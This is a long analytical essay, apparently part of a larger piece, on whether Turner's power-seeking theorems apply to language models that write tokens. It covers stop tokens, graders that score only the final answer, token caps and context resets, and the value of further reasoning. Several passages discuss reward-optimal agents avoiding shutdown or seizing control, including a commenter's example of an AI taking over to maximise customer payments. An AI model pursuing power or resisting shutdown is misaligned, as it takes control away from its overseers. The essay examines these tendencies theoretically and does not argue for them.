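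Turner accepted that most reward functions do not favour taking over the world in the atom model. That model has the same structure as an MDP in which the agent writes one string after another, and renaming the states cannot change which actions tend to be optimal. If most reward functions favoured taking over the world in the atom model, most would also have to favour some kinds of string over others in the text model, which he considered absurd.

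But ofer had in mind a particular reward, the money a customer pays over a long period, and the best way to maximise it might well involve seizing control. Turner answered that instrumental convergence is a claim about most reward functions, so one example doesn't establish it. In ofer's view, a count of all reward functions would matter only if someone picked an AI's reward function uniformly at random. He or she preferred Bostrom's informal thesis about a wide range of goals, with each goal weighted by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues it.

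Turner is right about the count, and his argument from renaming the states is another form of the sibling swap. The commenter's complaint resembles Thorstad's, that we can learn little from a count of permutations about the goals an agent is likely to have, and it is compatible with Turner's argument.

When chance affects what follows an action, equal POWER does not guarantee a tie between actions. Suppose a chatbot can open with x, to which the customer always gives the same reply, or with y, to which the customer replies yes or no with equal probability. The chatbot then picks one of two closing messages, and each complete conversation has an independent uniform reward. The expected best reward is 2/3 after either opening, so POWER is equal. Yet x is the better opening with probability 19/36, or about 53%. The chatbot's expected reward after y is an average over the two replies, which makes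 very high values rarer. Pure chain of thought involves no such chance, so the tie is exact.

### Adding a log of every action

The commenter also had a more general objection. Turner quotes an early version of it in *MDPs are not subjective* and names the commenter, ofer, in the essay's forum version, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. In ofer's example, a student records every action in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. Each history then leads to a different state, so the states form a tree with constant branching, apart from the loops at its terminal states. According to ofer, all states then have equal POWER.

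This claim is too strong as stated, because the toy model is a tree of this kind and its POWER falls from 8/9 to 1/2. But the objection needs only equality between the actions available at each point, and that holds. It seems strange that a blog with no effect on anything could remove an agent's reason to stay switched on.

Suppose an agent first chooses whether to switch itself off, and then chooses left or right. The second choice takes it into the left or right room if it is on, and has no effect if it is off. The three outcomes are off, left room and right room. As in the Pac-Man example, staying on is optimal under four of the six reward functions that assign them 10, 5 and 0.

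Adding a log that records both choices splits the off outcome in two, because the log shows whether the switched-off agent chose left or right. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Twelve of these favour staying on and twelve favour switching off, so the tendency to stay on has apparently vanished.

Turner replied that the original goals still exist in the larger model and favour the same actions as before. The six reward functions still split four to two, but they are now a special set because each gives the two off outcomes the same reward. The new majority consists of goals that reward a switched-off agent differently depending on what it wrote in its log. The six now belong to three different orbits, each of which is tied when counted in full. Depending on the reward for being off, the four outcomes have rewards 10, 10, 5, 0 or 10, 5, 5, 0 or 10, 5,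 0, 0, and no permutation turns one of these lists into another.

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner adds that once developers have fixed what the agent observes and what actions it can take, the dynamics of the task determine the MDP, so modellers can't include whatever they like. Saying that "game over" in Pac-Man is really five googolplex different states would be a false claim about how the game is encoded. If it were true, and reward functions could tell those states apart, optimal policies really would tend to die immediately.

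The same test supports including the log for a language model, because the model's input is the whole prefix. The feature that looked artificial in the student's blog is a standard part of the token-level MDP.

The commenter argued that the log need not be a separate object in other settings either. A security camera could do the same job if its recording is part of the state, and in a deterministic world with reversible physics, the present state may reveal everything the agent has done. Turner replied that once the agent is destroyed, its choices no longer affect the recording, whereas the hypothetical log would keep recording them. In the small example, a camera would show the same thing whether the switched-off agent "chose" left or right, which leaves three outcomes and restores the majority for staying on. The commenter answered that one could still assume a log that detects the choices.

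Their remaining disagreement was about simplicity. Most reward functions that depend on the log are long lists of unrelated values. Specifying an arbitrary yes-or-no reward for every possible sequence of 20 two-way choices takes about a million bits, while "1 if the agent is on, otherwise 0" takes very few. If simpler goals are more likely, as ofer proposed, goals that ignore the log could matter again. Turner doubted this was guaranteed, because a short goal can also reward a log for beginning with certain actions. But he agreed that the goals people want to give an agent are highly structured, and that instrumental convergence should still appear in practice.

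A prior that favours simpler reward functions can also break the tie between tokens, although the sibling swap limits how far. One can describe a swapped reward function by describing the original and adding an instruction to exchange the two branches. If that instruction takes c bits and every extra bit halves a reward function's prior probability, the reward functions that favour a are together at most 2ᶜ times as probable as those that favour b, and vice versa. This limit is loose, since ten bits already allow a factor of 1,024. Which token gains depends on how one describes goals, which the shape of the tree does not determine.

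### Goals over actions, observations and states

Turner later compared three kinds of goal using an agent that controls a black-and-white image by flipping one pixel at each step. If the agent flips pixel 1 first, it "dies" and the image never changes again. Otherwise it can keep flipping pixels until the episode ends.

In a four-step episode with a four-pixel image, three choices remain after the first, so opening with either pixel 1 or pixel 2 leaves 4³ = 64 possible sequences of actions. Each sequence produces a different series of images after pixel 2, but all 64 produce the same series after pixel 1.

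The last column below assumes that all the outcomes being compared have different rewards.

| What the goal depends on | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Share of permutations favouring pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history of actions and images | 64 | 64 | 1/2 |
| The history of images | 1 | 64 | 64/65 |
| The final state | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |

The final row is for an MDP with γ = 1 where the agent stays in its last state forever, so only that state's reward counts. The state includes whether the agent is dead. Four pixels can form sixteen images, but four flips always change an even number of pixels, so a living agent can end with only eight of these images. Many histories share a final image, so the majority is smaller than in the row above.

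The gap grows rapidly with size. With a 100-by-100 image and fifty steps, 10¹⁹⁶ image histories remain available after pixel 2, compared with one after pixel 1. Turner concluded that instrumental convergence is extremely strong for goals over observations, moderate for goals over states, and absent for goals over action-observation histories. For goals of this last kind, he concluded, optimal behaviour tends to look like "random twitching".

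In the token-level MDP, the last state is the complete string, which contains every action the model took and everything it observed. The three kinds of goal are therefore the same for text, and the count is even, as in the top row, although the MDP attaches its rewards to states, as in the final row. A majority can favour one token only if some different strings must receive the same reward, as they do when a checker uses only the final answer.

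### Any output is optimal for some goal

Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the original theorems, had made the related argument that any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility if utility can depend on the whole history. He was answering several writers on AI risk, who had reasoned that expected-utility maximisers are dangerous and that a highly intelligent agent will look like one to us, because we could not catch it making inconsistent choices.

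His construction works for any policy. It gives the agent one unit of utility each time the agent does what the policy would do after that history, and nothing otherwise. The policy then maximises utility, even if it belongs to a robot that only twitches. In the toy model, a policy that writes abb gets 3 units, and any policy that departs from it at some step gets at most 2. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point, that whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that ranks the resulting history above every other.

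The same reasoning applies to rewards for finished text. Each of the eight strings in the toy model has a reward function that gives 1 to that string and 0 to the rest. These eight functions form one orbit, and four of them favour each opening token. So if we know only that a model writes optimally for some reward function over strings, we have no reason to expect one next token over another.

Shah thought people were quite likely to build AI systems that pursue outcomes, but that this prediction depends on facts about people and training that can't be derived from theorems about consistent choice. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes his conclusion about the theorems, taking goal-directed to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Other critics have replied that reinforcement learning rewards systems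 for results, so training would remove a preference for running in circles. That may well be true, but it is a claim about which goals training selects, and it is compatible with Shah's construction.

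## What changes when the text can end and only the answer is scored?

The exact tie between tokens depended on all outputs having the same length. Real models choose when to finish by emitting a stop token, and graders usually check only the final answer. Once a model can stop, continuing is better than stopping for most reward functions. If the reward depends only on the answer, that majority shrinks and almost every preference between ordinary tokens disappears.

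### Adding a stop token

Suppose the toy model has a stop token and can write at most three ordinary tokens, after which the episode ends automatically. It can now produce fifteen complete strings: the empty string, two strings with one token, four with two and eight with three. As before, γ = 1 and each complete string has an independent reward from the same continuous distribution, so all fifteen are equally likely to be the best. Stopping at once produces only the empty string, so it is optimal with probability 1/15. Seven strings begin with a and seven with b, so each of these opening tokens is optimal with probability 7/15.

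For a vocabulary of k ordinary tokens and a prefix with m tokens left, the number of reachable strings, including the one that ends here, is:

N(m) = 1 + k + k² + … + kᵐ = (kᵐ⁺¹ − 1) / (k − 1)

Stopping is optimal with probability 1 / N(m), and each ordinary token is optimal with probability N(m − 1) / N(m). In the toy model, k is 2.

| Tokens left | Reachable strings | Probability that stopping is optimal | Probability for a, and for b |
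|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 1/15 | 7/15 |
| 2 | 7 | 1/7 | 3/7 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The ordinary tokens still tie with each other, because the sibling swap pairs every string after token a with a string of the same length after token b.

Eight of the fifteen strings, or 53%, have the maximum length. In general, the share is about 1 − 1/k, where k is the vocabulary size. With 128,000 tokens, it is about 99.9992%, so a reward function drawn this way almost certainly favours writing to the maximum length.

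This is formally the same as the shutdown result. Each finished string is a terminal state, and by Corollary 6.14 average-optimal policies tend not to end in any one terminal state picked in advance. But the corollary applies equally to every string. Finishing with aab is optimal with probability 1/15, the same as stopping at once, and stopping at once is unlikely to be optimal only because it produces one particular string.

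An agent that avoids shutdown can keep acting, in some environments forever, and can use whatever it has acquired, while a model that avoids the stop token gets at most m more tokens before the reset. Stopping is also how a model submits its answer, whereas shutting down an agent usually leaves its work unfinished.

Real models stop much earlier than the count suggests. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, up to 64,000 tokens per response. It hit the limit in 7% of its attempts at problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and in none of its attempts at GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On programming problems it hit the limit 45% of the time, still far below 99.9992%. The count assumed that each string's reward is unrelated to the rewards of other strings, and nobody trains models on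 rewards like that.

### Rewards that depend on a few features

Designers usually reward features they can observe, such as points in a game or a solved Rubik's cube, and have no practical way to give each of a trillion states its own value. Turner later examined how this affects his theorems. In one example, an agent on a small grid can go left, where the only shape it can reach is a triangle, or right, where it can reach a circle or a star. There are two final squares on the left and three on the right. If every square can have its own reward, the original theorems guarantee only that at least half the permutations favour going right. If the reward depends only on the shape, the guarantee rises to two thirds, because two of the three shapes are on the right.

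Restricting the rewards can also weaken a majority. Turner notes that some choices of features turn a ratio of 1,000 to 1 in favour of survival into an even split. In other cases the theorems no longer apply. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's two coordinates, which are negative on the left and positive on the right. An agent with two negative weights goes left, and it still goes left if we swap the weights. The proof needs a swap that reverses the agent's preference, and no such swap exists here.

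When a model answering questions is scored only on its final answer, two strings with the same answer must have the same reward, so we may count only permutations that exchange the values of whole answers. This removes nearly all preferences between ordinary tokens. While the model has room to write any answer, it can do so after any ordinary token, so the best attainable reward is the same whichever token it picks. Two such tokens, a and b, are therefore equally good under every reward function, whereas when every string had its own reward, a was strictly better under half the reward functions and b under the other half.

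Stopping still closes off answers, but going on is strictly better for a smaller majority of reward functions. Suppose there are four possible answers with four different values, and the model has just written answer A. There are 24 ways to assign the values to the answers, and each is a reward function. In 18 of them, or three quarters, another answer is better than A, so going on is strictly better than stopping. In the other six, A is best and the model loses nothing by stopping. With n answers the fraction is (n − 1)/n, regardless of how many strings lead to each answer.

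### Answering at once or waiting

Suppose exactly one of four candidates, A, B, C and D, is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. This gives four reward functions, one for each possible correct answer, and together they form an orbit.

From an unfinished prefix with enough room left, the best attainable reward is 1 under all four reward functions, so its average is 1. A submitted answer chosen at random is correct under one reward function and wrong under the other three, so its average reward is 1/4. With γ = 1, these averages are the POWER of the two states, so submitting an answer cuts the model's POWER from 1 to 1/4.

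That gives an optimal policy no reason to wait. If C is correct, submitting C now earns 1, and so does writing another thousand tokens and then submitting C. The same is true of the correct answer under each of the other reward functions. Waiting is optimal in all four cases and submitting A is optimal in only one, so waiting "tends to be optimal" compared with submitting A. But a policy that is optimal for a known reward function would submit A only if A is correct, and submitting the correct answer now is also optimal in all four cases. As before, the drop in POWER would matter only if the goal changed afterwards.

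Even a small length penalty breaks the tie in favour of answering at once. Suppose each token reduces the reward by λ and the correct answer takes c tokens to write. Answering at once then gives a reward of 1 − λc, while answering after t more tokens gives 1 − λ(c + t). For any positive λ, answering at once is strictly better under all four reward functions. With λ = 0.0001, a thousand unnecessary tokens reduce the reward by 0.1. A discount factor below 1 also favours answering sooner. This assumes that the policy already has the correct answer. If the answer is still uncertain, generating more tokens first may increase the reward.

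Without a penalty for length, the optimal value is the same at almost every prefix. Let B be the maximum number of tokens, and let c now include the stop token. If a prefix has n tokens and n + c is no more than B, at least one of its completions gives the correct answer and then stops, so the prefix's optimal value is 1. This is true whether the prefix contains a sound derivation, a page of nonsense or a confident wrong answer. With a limit of 8,000 tokens and an answer that takes ten, every prefix of up to 7,990 tokens has an optimal value of 1.

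The value of a prefix under the model's current policy can still vary greatly. A model might answer correctly 90% of the time after a good step and 10% of the time after a mistake, even though every answer is still reachable from both prefixes.

### What puts an answer out of reach

The model can revise an earlier answer only if it has tokens left and the grader accepts the revision. In the toy model, the answer is the last ordinary token before the text ends, and the correct answer is a. The table compares this rule with one that takes the first token as the answer.

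| Prefix | Best attainable reward if the last token counts | Best attainable reward if the first token counts |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| bb | 1 | 0 |
| bbb | 0 | 0 |
| abb | 0 | 1 |

When the last token counts, a model that has written b or bb can still write a and stop. Its answer is wrong if it stops at b or bb instead, or if it writes bbb, which leaves no room for another token. When the first token counts, an opening b loses the reward immediately, and an opening a secures it whatever follows. The transitions are the same in both columns, so whether a tentative answer commits the model depends entirely on the grading rule.

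The word "wait" in a chain of thought works the same way. Suppose a model writes that the answer is 12, then "wait", then that it forgot to carry a one and the answer is 22. The 12 remains in the text and in every later state, so the model can never return to a prefix without it. But a grader that takes the last answer scores only the 22.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a technique called budget forcing to control how long a model thinks. The software either inserts the marker that ends the model's thinking, which makes it answer, or suppresses that marker and appends "Wait", which makes it continue (*Continually self-improving AI*, 2026). Appending "Wait" often led the model to correct faulty steps. Budget forcing raised the accuracy of the paper's model, s1-32B, on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or about two more problems out of thirty.

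That gain doesn't carry over to every model. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, left budget forcing out of their comparisons because it lowered the accuracy of reasoning models. Zavidnyi and colleagues tried a stronger version on a copy of Qwen3.5-4B they had trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens. They deleted its final answer, appended "Wait", and repeated this up to four times. With 64,000 tokens available, accuracy rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0 on programming problems. It did not change on AIME, even though the model could still have generated the correct answers.

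### What a token limit does in training

During reinforcement learning, developers usually cap the length of each response to save computing power. In the experiments of Zavidnyi and colleagues, a response that reaches the cap without an answer earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. This scoring can hide what a model can answer. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B ran out of tokens on 96% of its attempts at GPQA-Diamond. When the researchers ended its thinking at the cap and prompted it for an answer, its accuracy rose by 56.2 points. Each question has four options, so blind guessing would account for about 24 of those points. The rest of the gain suggests that the model had often reasoned enough to answer but hadn't stopped.

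Training under a token cap teaches models to finish within it, but their responses stay short when the cap is removed. After training with a 4,000-token cap, Qwen3.5-4B was 34.8 points more accurate than the original model on AIME at that limit, but 30.2 points less accurate with 64,000 tokens available. With the larger limit, its responses averaged about 5,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the original. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization, and they found the same reversal in two other model families.

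They then varied the training with a cap of 8,000 tokens to find the cause. The table gives the change in AIME accuracy relative to the original model, in percentage points.

| Training | With 8,000 tokens | With 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| GRPO without division by response length | +39.3 | −23.1 |
| GRPO with an extra penalty near the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| GRPO with a forced answer at the cap | −2.2 | −1.6 |
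| Supervised training on naturally short solutions | −1.4 | +4.3 |
| Supervised training on solutions cut short at 4,000 tokens | +9.3 | −38.4 |

The forced answer is the most informative variation here, because a response that runs out of room can still earn the reward and an unfinished chain of thought no longer counts as a failure. With this change, both the gain at 8,000 tokens and the loss at 64,000 almost vanished. The comparison between the two kinds of supervised training is consistent with this result. Both sets of solutions were at most about 4,000 tokens long, but only the solutions that the researchers had cut short damaged the model's use of longer budgets. Dividing by response length, which the opening section described as a source of bias towards long wrong answers, made little difference.

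Each variation used one training run on a small model, and most of the accuracies have confidence intervals of about ±10 points. The largest differences are well outside that range. They are consistent with an optimal value that stays flat and then drops sharply at the cap, since training changed the model most when reaching the cap meant losing the whole reward.

### Designs that discard part of the history

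So far the state has contained every token. Aghajohari and colleagues change this with a method called Delethink. The model first writes up to 8,000 tokens. If it hasn't finished, the system clears the context and starts a new one with the question, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning, and the last 4,000 tokens. The model then writes up to 4,000 more tokens before the next reset. In five rounds it can write 24,000 tokens without ever having more than about 8,000 tokens of reasoning in context.

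The resets are meant to reduce computation. In a standard model, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so computation grows with the square of the length. With resets, it grows in proportion to the length. For responses averaging around 95,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training on one H100 processor would take 27 months in the standard way and seven months with Delethink.

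As in other designs that trim the context, different histories can now lead to the same state. If the toy model kept only its last token, the prefixes aa and ba would both become a, and the policy would have to treat them alike. If a grader accepted aab and rejected bab, that state would not contain enough information to determine whether b was the right way to finish.

When only the answer counts, a reset leaves every answer reachable but can still lose information. Suppose a model rules out two of four options early and never mentions this again. After the reset, it can still write any of the four, and the optimal value is still 1. But unless it repeats the work, it must guess among four options instead of two, so its expected reward falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

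Models lost little performance on most tasks. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Delethink matched or beat one trained in the standard way with the same 24,000-token limit. For models from the same family without Delethink training, using 8,000-token contexts, carrying over 1,000 tokens worked about as well as carrying over 7,000. The larger Qwen3 30B-A3B did better on mathematics and programming when it carried over more tokens. With the whole context reduced to 2,000 tokens, the models in the first family without Delethink training almost never finished within the limit.

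Crosswords were a harder test because the solver needs the words it has already found. Without special training, two larger models did about as well with resets as without them on 7-by-7 puzzles, but did worse with them on 14-by-14 puzzles. After a reset, the models could still write any word in any square, but they might no longer have the entries they had worked out earlier.

After resets, the visible text also no longer shows how much of the budget the model has used. The same text could come at the end of the second round, with plenty of room left, or at the end of the last, with none, so the text alone no longer determines the optimal value. This may help explain why the Delethink model kept improving when Aghajohari and colleagues let it write up to 128,000 tokens, while models trained in the standard way levelled off at their training limits. Similarly, they suggest that an untrained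 model wrote for longer with shorter contexts because each context looked as if it still had plenty of room, so the model emitted the stop token less often.

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) sets a stricter standard for what a shortened state must contain. Two histories should share a state only if every future action has the same consequences and rewards after both. A summary may fail this test even if it reads well. The current position in a puzzle passes it, because the moves that led there no longer matter.

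The first demonstration is a combination lock with ten positions and two possible actions. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. A small neural network given the current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps. A similar network given only the list of past actions had still not reached the end after 800,000. The first network had ten possible inputs, while the second had one for every possible history, and the number of histories doubles with every action.

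They then trained language models on Sudoku, Futoshiki (a number puzzle with inequality signs) and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes to marked squares. One version saw the starting board and a list of moves, and another saw only the current board. With Qwen3-4B, the first solved about 2% of Sokoban puzzles and under 1% of Futoshiki puzzles, while the second solved 76% and 75%. On Sudoku, where only six squares were blank, the gap was a few percentage points. A third version saw both the current board and the full history and solved 57% of the Sokoban puzzles and 44% of the Futoshiki puzzles. Seeing the current board accounts for most of the improvement, and removing the history adds the rest.

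This is only indirect evidence about chains of thought. Yuan and Xie made the models output moves without reasoning, because a model that could reason tended to work out the future boards itself and solve the whole puzzle at once. An ordinary chain of thought can therefore build its own version of the board. Their method also needs a reliable way to update the state. At test time a second model predicted each new board, and in their theory an error rate of ε per move weakens the performance guarantee for a task of H moves by up to 2H³ε. With ten moves and one error per 10,000 moves, the guarantee weakens by up to 0.2, out of a maximum total reward of 10.

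Board states also bring back differences that the token-level tree had removed. In Sokoban the player can push boxes but cannot pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Leaving the box free keeps more final boards reachable, including those with the box in the corner if the player can still push it there later. With γ = 1 and rewards only for final boards, leaving it free is at least as good under every reward function and strictly better under some. The same holds if the state keeps the full list of moves, provided histories that end in the same board earn the same reward. The preference for leaving the box free therefore returns because the reward depends on the board and some moves cannot be undone, not because text was deleted.

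## Why would a model delay its answer?

An optimal policy for a known reward function gains nothing by waiting, because it already writes the correct answer whenever it can. A real model does limited computation per token and is often uncertain which answer is right. Either limitation can make a later answer better than an earlier one.

### What a model can compute before it answers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Many operations can run side by side within a layer, but the number of layers limits how many can run one after another. When the model writes an intermediate result as a token, its next pass through the layers starts with that result in the input.

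Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times and asks where each one ended up. A transformer that has to answer immediately must combine all the shuffles within its fixed number of layers, and computer scientists widely conjecture that this is impossible for long enough lists of shuffles. The task is easy if the model can first write down the arrangement after each shuffle.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analyze which problems a transformer can solve depending on how many intermediate tokens it generates relative to the input's length.

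| Intermediate tokens | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve |
| Proportional to log n | At most those that need only logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to n | All those that a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups, and possibly more |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

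Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove a similar result for transformers whose numerical precision stays constant as the input grows. With T intermediate tokens, such a model can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on tasks such as combining permutations and repeatedly squaring a number. A few layers were enough when the models used a chain of thought, but without it they needed many more layers or failed.

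The claim that a chain of thought makes these models more powerful usually rests on conjectures, since nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, avoid such conjectures by comparing longer chains with shorter ones. They prove that, for inputs of length n, transformers can solve some problems with on the order of n¹·⁰¹ steps that they can't solve with on the order of n. Earlier results comparing transformers with ordinary computers imply such a gap only between n and n⁹ steps. To narrow this gap, Le and colleagues add meaningless symbols to the input, so that the same number of steps is a smaller power of the input's length. If transformers could solve only the same problems with n¹·⁰¹ steps as with n, this padding would extend the equality to n¹·⁰², then n¹·⁰³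 and eventually n⁹, contradicting the earlier results.

These theorems show what a transformer could do with suitable weights on inputs of unlimited length, but not that training finds those weights. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of such results, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe relating them to trained models as a central challenge.

Limits on what a transformer can compute explain why the optimal policy of the token-level MDP is a poor guide to when a model should answer. That policy can be any function from prefixes to tokens, including one that no transformer of a given depth can compute. The best policy that a particular transformer can compute may have to write a thousand tokens before answering. This kind of delay has little to do with keeping options open. In the cup-tracking example, the model delays its answer because it has not finished the calculation,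 and it need not compare rival answers along the way.

### Option value in economics

Economists have a theory of when to postpone a choice. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed it for decisions such as whether to build on wilderness. Delay can be worthwhile if the choice is hard to reverse, its outcome is uncertain, and the decision-maker will learn something relevant in time to use it.

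Suppose building on a valley is worth 60 (in millions), while preserving it is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. An authority that must decide now should build, since preservation is worth only 50 on average. Now suppose it can wait a year and learn what preservation is worth, but waiting reduces the value of building to 55. It will then preserve the valley if preservation is worth 100 and build if it is worth nothing. Waiting is therefore worth (100 + 55) / 2 = 77.5 on average, which is more than the 60 from building now.

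The authority has a reason to wait only because all three conditions hold. If it could restore the valley later at no cost, it could build now and undo the work if necessary. If it already knew the valley's value, it could make the right choice today. If it would learn nothing during the year, waiting would only reduce the 60 to 55.

The quasi-option value is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes it from the Dixit–Pindyck option value, which is the net gain from keeping the option open. In the example, an authority that waits and learns nothing gets 55, and learning adds 22.5, which is the quasi-option value. The Dixit–Pindyck value is 17.5, the gain from waiting and learning compared with building at once, because waiting itself lowers the payoff by 5.

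Uncertainty and learning do not always favour caution when the choice is how much to build rather than whether to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that they do if information becomes more valuable as the decision-maker keeps more flexibility. A final answer is usually all or nothing, like the choice of whether to build, so the simple theory that uncertainty and learning favour caution fits it fairly well.

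### Do the conditions hold for reasoning text?

A model can't change its answer after it emits the stop token, because the episode ends there. Before that, it can usually write a tentative answer and replace it later, since a grader that takes the last answer ignores earlier ones. The value of keeping options open can therefore explain why a model delays the stop token, but it gives the model no reason to avoid writing a tentative answer early. If the grader took the first answer instead, the model would also have a reason to delay writing any answer.

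The question contains everything needed to work out the product of 17 and 24, so a model can be uncertain only because it has not yet done the calculation or might have made a mistake. This differs from uncertainty about the value of a valley, which may depend on future events.

The learning condition is the hardest to meet. The authority in the example can leave the valley alone and read the experts' report next year, but a model in a pure chain of thought receives no new information from outside and learns only what it works out for itself. A model that writes a page of pleasantries keeps every answer available but may have learned nothing. To benefit from the delay, it needs to do a calculation or a check whose result could change its answer.

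### What a check is worth

Suppose a model considers two hypotheses, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and earns 1 for submitting the correct one. If it answers now, it should choose A, and its expected reward is 0.6. It could instead run a check, perhaps by substituting the answer back into an equation, that points to the correct hypothesis 90% of the time whichever one that is. The four possible cases have these probabilities:

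| | Check favours A | Check favours B |
|---|---|---|
| A is correct | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| B is correct | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The probability of A rises to 0.54/0.58, or about 93%, if the check favours A, and the probability of B rises to 0.36/0.42, or about 86%, if it favours B. The model should follow the check in both cases, which makes it correct with probability 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.9. The check is worth 0.3 before the length penalty. At the earlier rate of 0.0001 per token, a 500-token check incurs a penalty of 0.05, leaving a net gain of 0.25. The net gain falls to zero at 3,000 tokens.

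A check that is right only 55% of the time does not help here. If it favours A, the probability of A rises from 60% to about 65%, and if it favours B, the probability of A falls to about 55%. The model should answer A either way, so its chance of being correct stays at 60%. A check that always confirms the current favourite, such as a model rereading its own argument and approving it every time, also cannot change the answer.

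The value of a check also depends on the probabilities the model assigned beforehand. If A had a probability of 0.95, even the 90% check would have no value on its own, because A would still be the better answer after an unfavourable result. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify more reasoning either. If a model assigns equal probability to two answers and has no way to tell them apart, it should pick one and stop.

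### POWER as the value of learning later

The same calculation shows what POWER measures. Because the best policy can differ from one reward function to the next, an average of best values describes an agent that learns its reward function before it chooses. An agent that has to choose without learning it can only pick the option with the best average. If each option y has a reward R(y) that depends on the unknown reward function, the difference between the two agents is:

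E[max R(y)] − max E[R(y)]

Both maxima are over the available options. Decision theorists call this difference the expected value of perfect information. It can't be negative, because the informed agent can ignore what it has learned and make the uninformed agent's choice.

If the reward is 1 for the correct answer, each possible correct answer defines a different reward function. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, an informed model earns 1 and an uninformed one earns 0.6 on average, so perfect information is worth 0.4. The 90% check provides 0.3 of that 0.4. With four equally likely answers, perfect information is worth 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, which is also the most that further reasoning could add for a model that does not yet have the right answer. The previous section found that POWER falls by the same amount when a model submits one of four candidates.

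The identity requires two assumptions. The distribution over reward functions must match the agent's own beliefs, whereas a theorist calculating POWER may choose any distribution. The agent must also learn the reward function fully, and without losing reward, before it gives up any options. If it learns the function only partly, or loses reward while learning it, POWER overstates the value of keeping options open.

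In the counterexample from Turner and colleagues, the best first move depends on when the agent learns its rewards. An agent that knows them from the start usually goes north-east, even though the state to the north has more POWER. An agent that will learn them only after the first move should go north, where it expects 3/4 instead of 2/3. The environment is the same in both cases, so the second agent prefers the state with more options because it expects to learn its rewards later.

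### The value of a computation

In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied this reasoning to thinking itself. A computation changes nothing in the outside world, so it is useful only if it leads to a better choice. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing:

value of computation = E[best expected reward afterwards] − best expected reward now − cost

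For the 90% check, this is 0.9 − 0.6 − cost. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, describes computing as pointless when it takes more time than it is worth or cannot make any difference.

A model that considers only the next computation can stop too early, because a step with no value by itself can make a later step useful. Suppose the earlier model, which gives A a probability of 0.95, can run the 90% check twice, with independent errors. The first check alone can't change its answer, because even if it favours B, which happens 14% of the time, the probability of A falls only to about 68%. But a second check would then raise the chance of a correct answer to 90%. Running the second check only when the first favours B raises overall accuracy from 95% to 98.1%.

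Researchers have used the idea both to train models and to decide when they should stop reasoning. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) trains models with a reward based on the value of computation, which balances performance against the computation that reasoning uses. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as a failure to weigh the benefit of further reasoning against the extra computation, and uses a separate controller to regulate the reasoning.

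*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov et al., 2026) trains a small network to predict four things from a model's internal activations: whether an answer given now would be correct, whether the answer at the natural end would be correct, whether any later stopping point would offer a correct answer, and whether the current answer would match the final one. A simple rule then uses these predictions to maximise correctness minus a penalty for each token. The network considers later stopping points because a model that continues can still stop before the end, and it may reach the right answer halfway through and then abandon it.

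On five sets of mathematics problems unlike those used in training, this method cut tokens by an average of 41% for Qwen3-1.7B and 51% for OLMo-3-7B-Think without reducing average accuracy. These reductions are for the settings that did best on the test results, so a developer who had to choose a setting in advance might get smaller ones. Still, much of these models' additional reasoning seems not to have improved their scores. There are economic reasons for a model to delay its answer, but they don't explain all the delay in practice.

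### Reasoning as a search under uncertainty

A model that can run many checks has to plan which to run and when to change course. The general framework for such problems is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the agent does not know which of several MDPs it is in and updates its beliefs as it acts. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver who brakes a few times to find out how slippery the track is, which slows the first lap but improves later ones. A driver who already knew the track would not need these tests, so even the best learner typically gets less reward at first than the optimal policy for the true MDP. According to *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026), finding the best learner exactly is intractable except in a few special cases.

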